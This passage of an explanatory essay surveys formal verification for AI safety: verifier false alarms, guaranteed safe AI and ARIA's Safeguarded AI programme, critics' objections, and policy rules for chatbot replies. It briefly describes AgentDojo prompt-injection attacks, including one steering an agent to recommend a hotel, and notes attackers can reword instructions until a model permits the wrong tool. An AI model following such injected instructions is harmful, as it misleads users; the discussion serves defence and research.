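False alarms are a bigger worry, and Bhat and colleagues analyse them with a simple model in which the reasoning is either on track or off track at each step. Suppose on-track reasoning has a 2% chance of going off track at each step, and off-track reasoning has an 8% chance of recovering. In the long run, the reasoning is on track 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%, of the time. Now add a verifier that catches 90% of off-track steps, with feedback that fixes half of those it catches. The chance of recovering rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 46%, and the reasoning is on track about 96% of the time. But suppose the verifier also interrupts 30% of on-track steps, and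 half of these interruptions push the reasoning off track. The chance of going off track then rises to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%, and the reasoning is on track only about 74% of the time, which is worse than the 80% without a verifier.

In a test of telecom customer service, the open model Qwen3-30B scored 32.2% without interwhen. The score rose to 42.1% with verifiers that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from the company's policy, and to 71.1% after the researchers examined some failures and added rules that the policy lacked. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, while the task required exactly 2 GB. Finally, a small language model identified the actions each customer's request required, and checking for these raised the score to 87.7%.

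Most of the improvement came from better specifications, since the checks derived from the written policy added only about ten points. A version with verifiers proved correct in Lean scored 83.8%, slightly less than the version with Python code that people had validated by hand. With the proofs, a reviewer needed to read only the specification, but the proofs couldn't add rules missing from it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

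These policies are about events inside a computer. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, to limit what a system does to the world outside. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

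Suppose a car controlled by a neural network approaches a stationary obstacle. The specification is that the car must stop in time. The world model includes the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is how quickly the brakes reduce it. The exact value of a is unknown because it depends on the road, but suppose it is at least 4 metres per second per second. At 20 metres per second, the car then needs at most 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. Ignoring any delay, a simple program that always brakes fully at that distance will stop the car in time, whatever the network outputs.

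The world model doesn't need to be exact as long as its ranges contain the true values, as with interval arithmetic. If the speedometer could be wrong by 1 metre per second, the program can assume a speed of 21 and brake at about 55 metres. But on ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second per second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the road would be false.

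Dalrymple and colleagues describe weaker and stronger versions of each part. A world model may be a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, a set of causal models that experts can inspect, or a description proved to agree with basic physics. Verification can range from tests, to a bound on the probability of failure, to a complete proof. A "guaranteed safe" system might therefore come with anything from a well-tested estimate to a theorem, so users need to know which kind of guarantee it has.

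### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Nine teams received money to apply the methods in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. One Oxford project aims to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, which companies have avoided doing because this kind of AI lacks safety guarantees. Another Oxford project uses probabilistic models to analyse AI systems that run business processes.

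The programme has since changed direction. It had planned to fund work on a general-purpose version of guaranteed safe AI, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists that part as cancelled. In a November interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership said it had stopped selecting a team and widened the work on tools. Those tools were originally for proving properties of systems that control physical equipment, but now also cover software and hardware verification.

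According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will apply the tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products. The thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software package that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

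ARIA's new focus is on software, where specifications are easier to write and proof checkers already exist. The harder problem of modelling the physical world now has a smaller place in the plan than it did in 2024, though ARIA hasn't said that world models failed.

### Objections and replies

A guarantee about the physical world requires an accurate world model, good data about the current situation, a specification that covers the harm, some way to deal with the learned system, and a result that justifies the effort. Critics have challenged all of these.

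Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to express in symbols. In his example, engineers formally checked the Perseverance rover's landing software for internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

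Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders reply that it is possible to prove a narrower claim, such as that a DNA synthesizer could never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Checking the list requires comparing strings of letters, not simulating a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed to bound the risk that a sequence has any harmful use, and a list doesn't do that for a virus nobody has seen before.

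Even a perfect set of rules would need data to start from. Dickson points out that a map of about a millionth of a human brain that Google scientists published in 2024 took up 1.4 petabytes. Conservative ranges can make up for poor measurements, as they did for the car's speed. An engineer knows roughly how inaccurate a speedometer can be and how slippery a wet road can get, but nobody can give useful limits for how a brain responds to a message or a body to a new virus.

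Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry list related difficulties in their work on verified AI. The first is that a self-driving car's environment includes people whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. They propose stating the assumptions about the environment and monitoring them while the system runs. The car in the example could measure how well its tyres grip and slow down before it reaches the ice. This protects against a false assumption only if somebody thought to monitor it and the warning comes early enough.

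They also note that nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. They suggest specifying what the whole car must do, such as keeping a certain distance from people, instead of what the vision network must recognize. The specification is then exact, but the car still has to detect where people are.

The learned component is difficult to analyse because a network may have millions of parameters, and tools for verifying networks don't scale to the largest ones. FORGE and the braking program avoid this problem by treating the network as untrusted and checking its actions. That doesn't work if the check relies on the network for its facts. If the vision network misses a pedestrian, the braking program won't brake for them. Seshia later co-authored the 2024 proposal with Dalrymple, so he evidently regards these as problems to solve.

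Hatfield-Dodds objects that other methods often provide more assurance for the same effort. The AgentDojo results partly support him. Letting a language model choose the tools stopped most attacks and completed more ordinary tasks than either FORGE policy. But the test used a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a language model allows the wrong tool, but rewording doesn't change where an email is going or which files the agent has opened.

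AI provers will probably weaken the objection that verification costs too much. They can already write many proofs that would have taken specialists months, and a company could afford to verify a policy engine or a braking program that it would previously only have tested. But AI also makes testing cheaper (one agent ran more than 100 million tests on lean-zip), so proof won't necessarily become better value than testing.

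Making proofs easier to produce does much less to answer the objections about the world. A prover can't measure the friction of a road or discover what a new virus does. AI may help answer these scientific questions too, but through experiments and data. A faster prover also can't supply a specification when people disagree about what it should say. They can agree on a safe distance from a pedestrian, but not on what counts as a misleading message.

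### When the words do the harm

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. The chatbot recommends aspirin, which raises the risk of serious bleeding. A policy that restricts tool use wouldn't block this answer, because the chatbot hasn't opened a file, sent an email or spent any money.

The AgentDojo tests included an attack of this kind, which tried to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. FORGE didn't check the agent's final reply. After Palumbo and colleagues set aside the blocked attempts, all the attacks that still succeeded against the two FORGE policies in the table were of this type, 22 in 9,490 runs. The share is small because few of the attacks were aimed at the reply, and it doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm with words.

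A developer could treat each reply as an action that needs permission:

`Deny(m) :- Recommends(m, d), Takes(patient, e), Interacts(d, e).`

This rule blocks any message m that recommends a drug d if d interacts with a drug e that the patient takes. Given the facts, Datalog gives a definite answer. A medical database can supply the interactions and the patient's record can supply the prescriptions, but a program still has to determine what the message recommends.

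Searching for the word "aspirin" would also block "Don't take aspirin while you're on warfarin", a warning the patient needs, and would miss "the usual painkiller is fine". A language model could distinguish these messages, and FORGE allows policies to consult one, but the guarantee would then depend on whether that model interprets the message correctly. This is the same problem as translating text into logic, and here a mistake could injure someone.

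The rule also covers only what the chatbot recommends. If a patient describes crushing chest pain and the chatbot replies with breathing exercises, the harm comes from what it left out. Another rule could require the reply to mention an ambulance whenever the patient has symptoms of a heart attack, but a program would first have to recognize those symptoms in the patient's own words.

A hospital can get a guarantee about its chatbot by restricting what it can send. If the chatbot may only send leaflets that doctors have approved, a simple program can prove that patients never receive any other text, though the chatbot might still choose the wrong leaflet. Alternatively, a policy could hold every reply about medicines until a pharmacist approves it. The hospital could then prove that a pharmacist approved the advice, but its accuracy would depend on the pharmacist.
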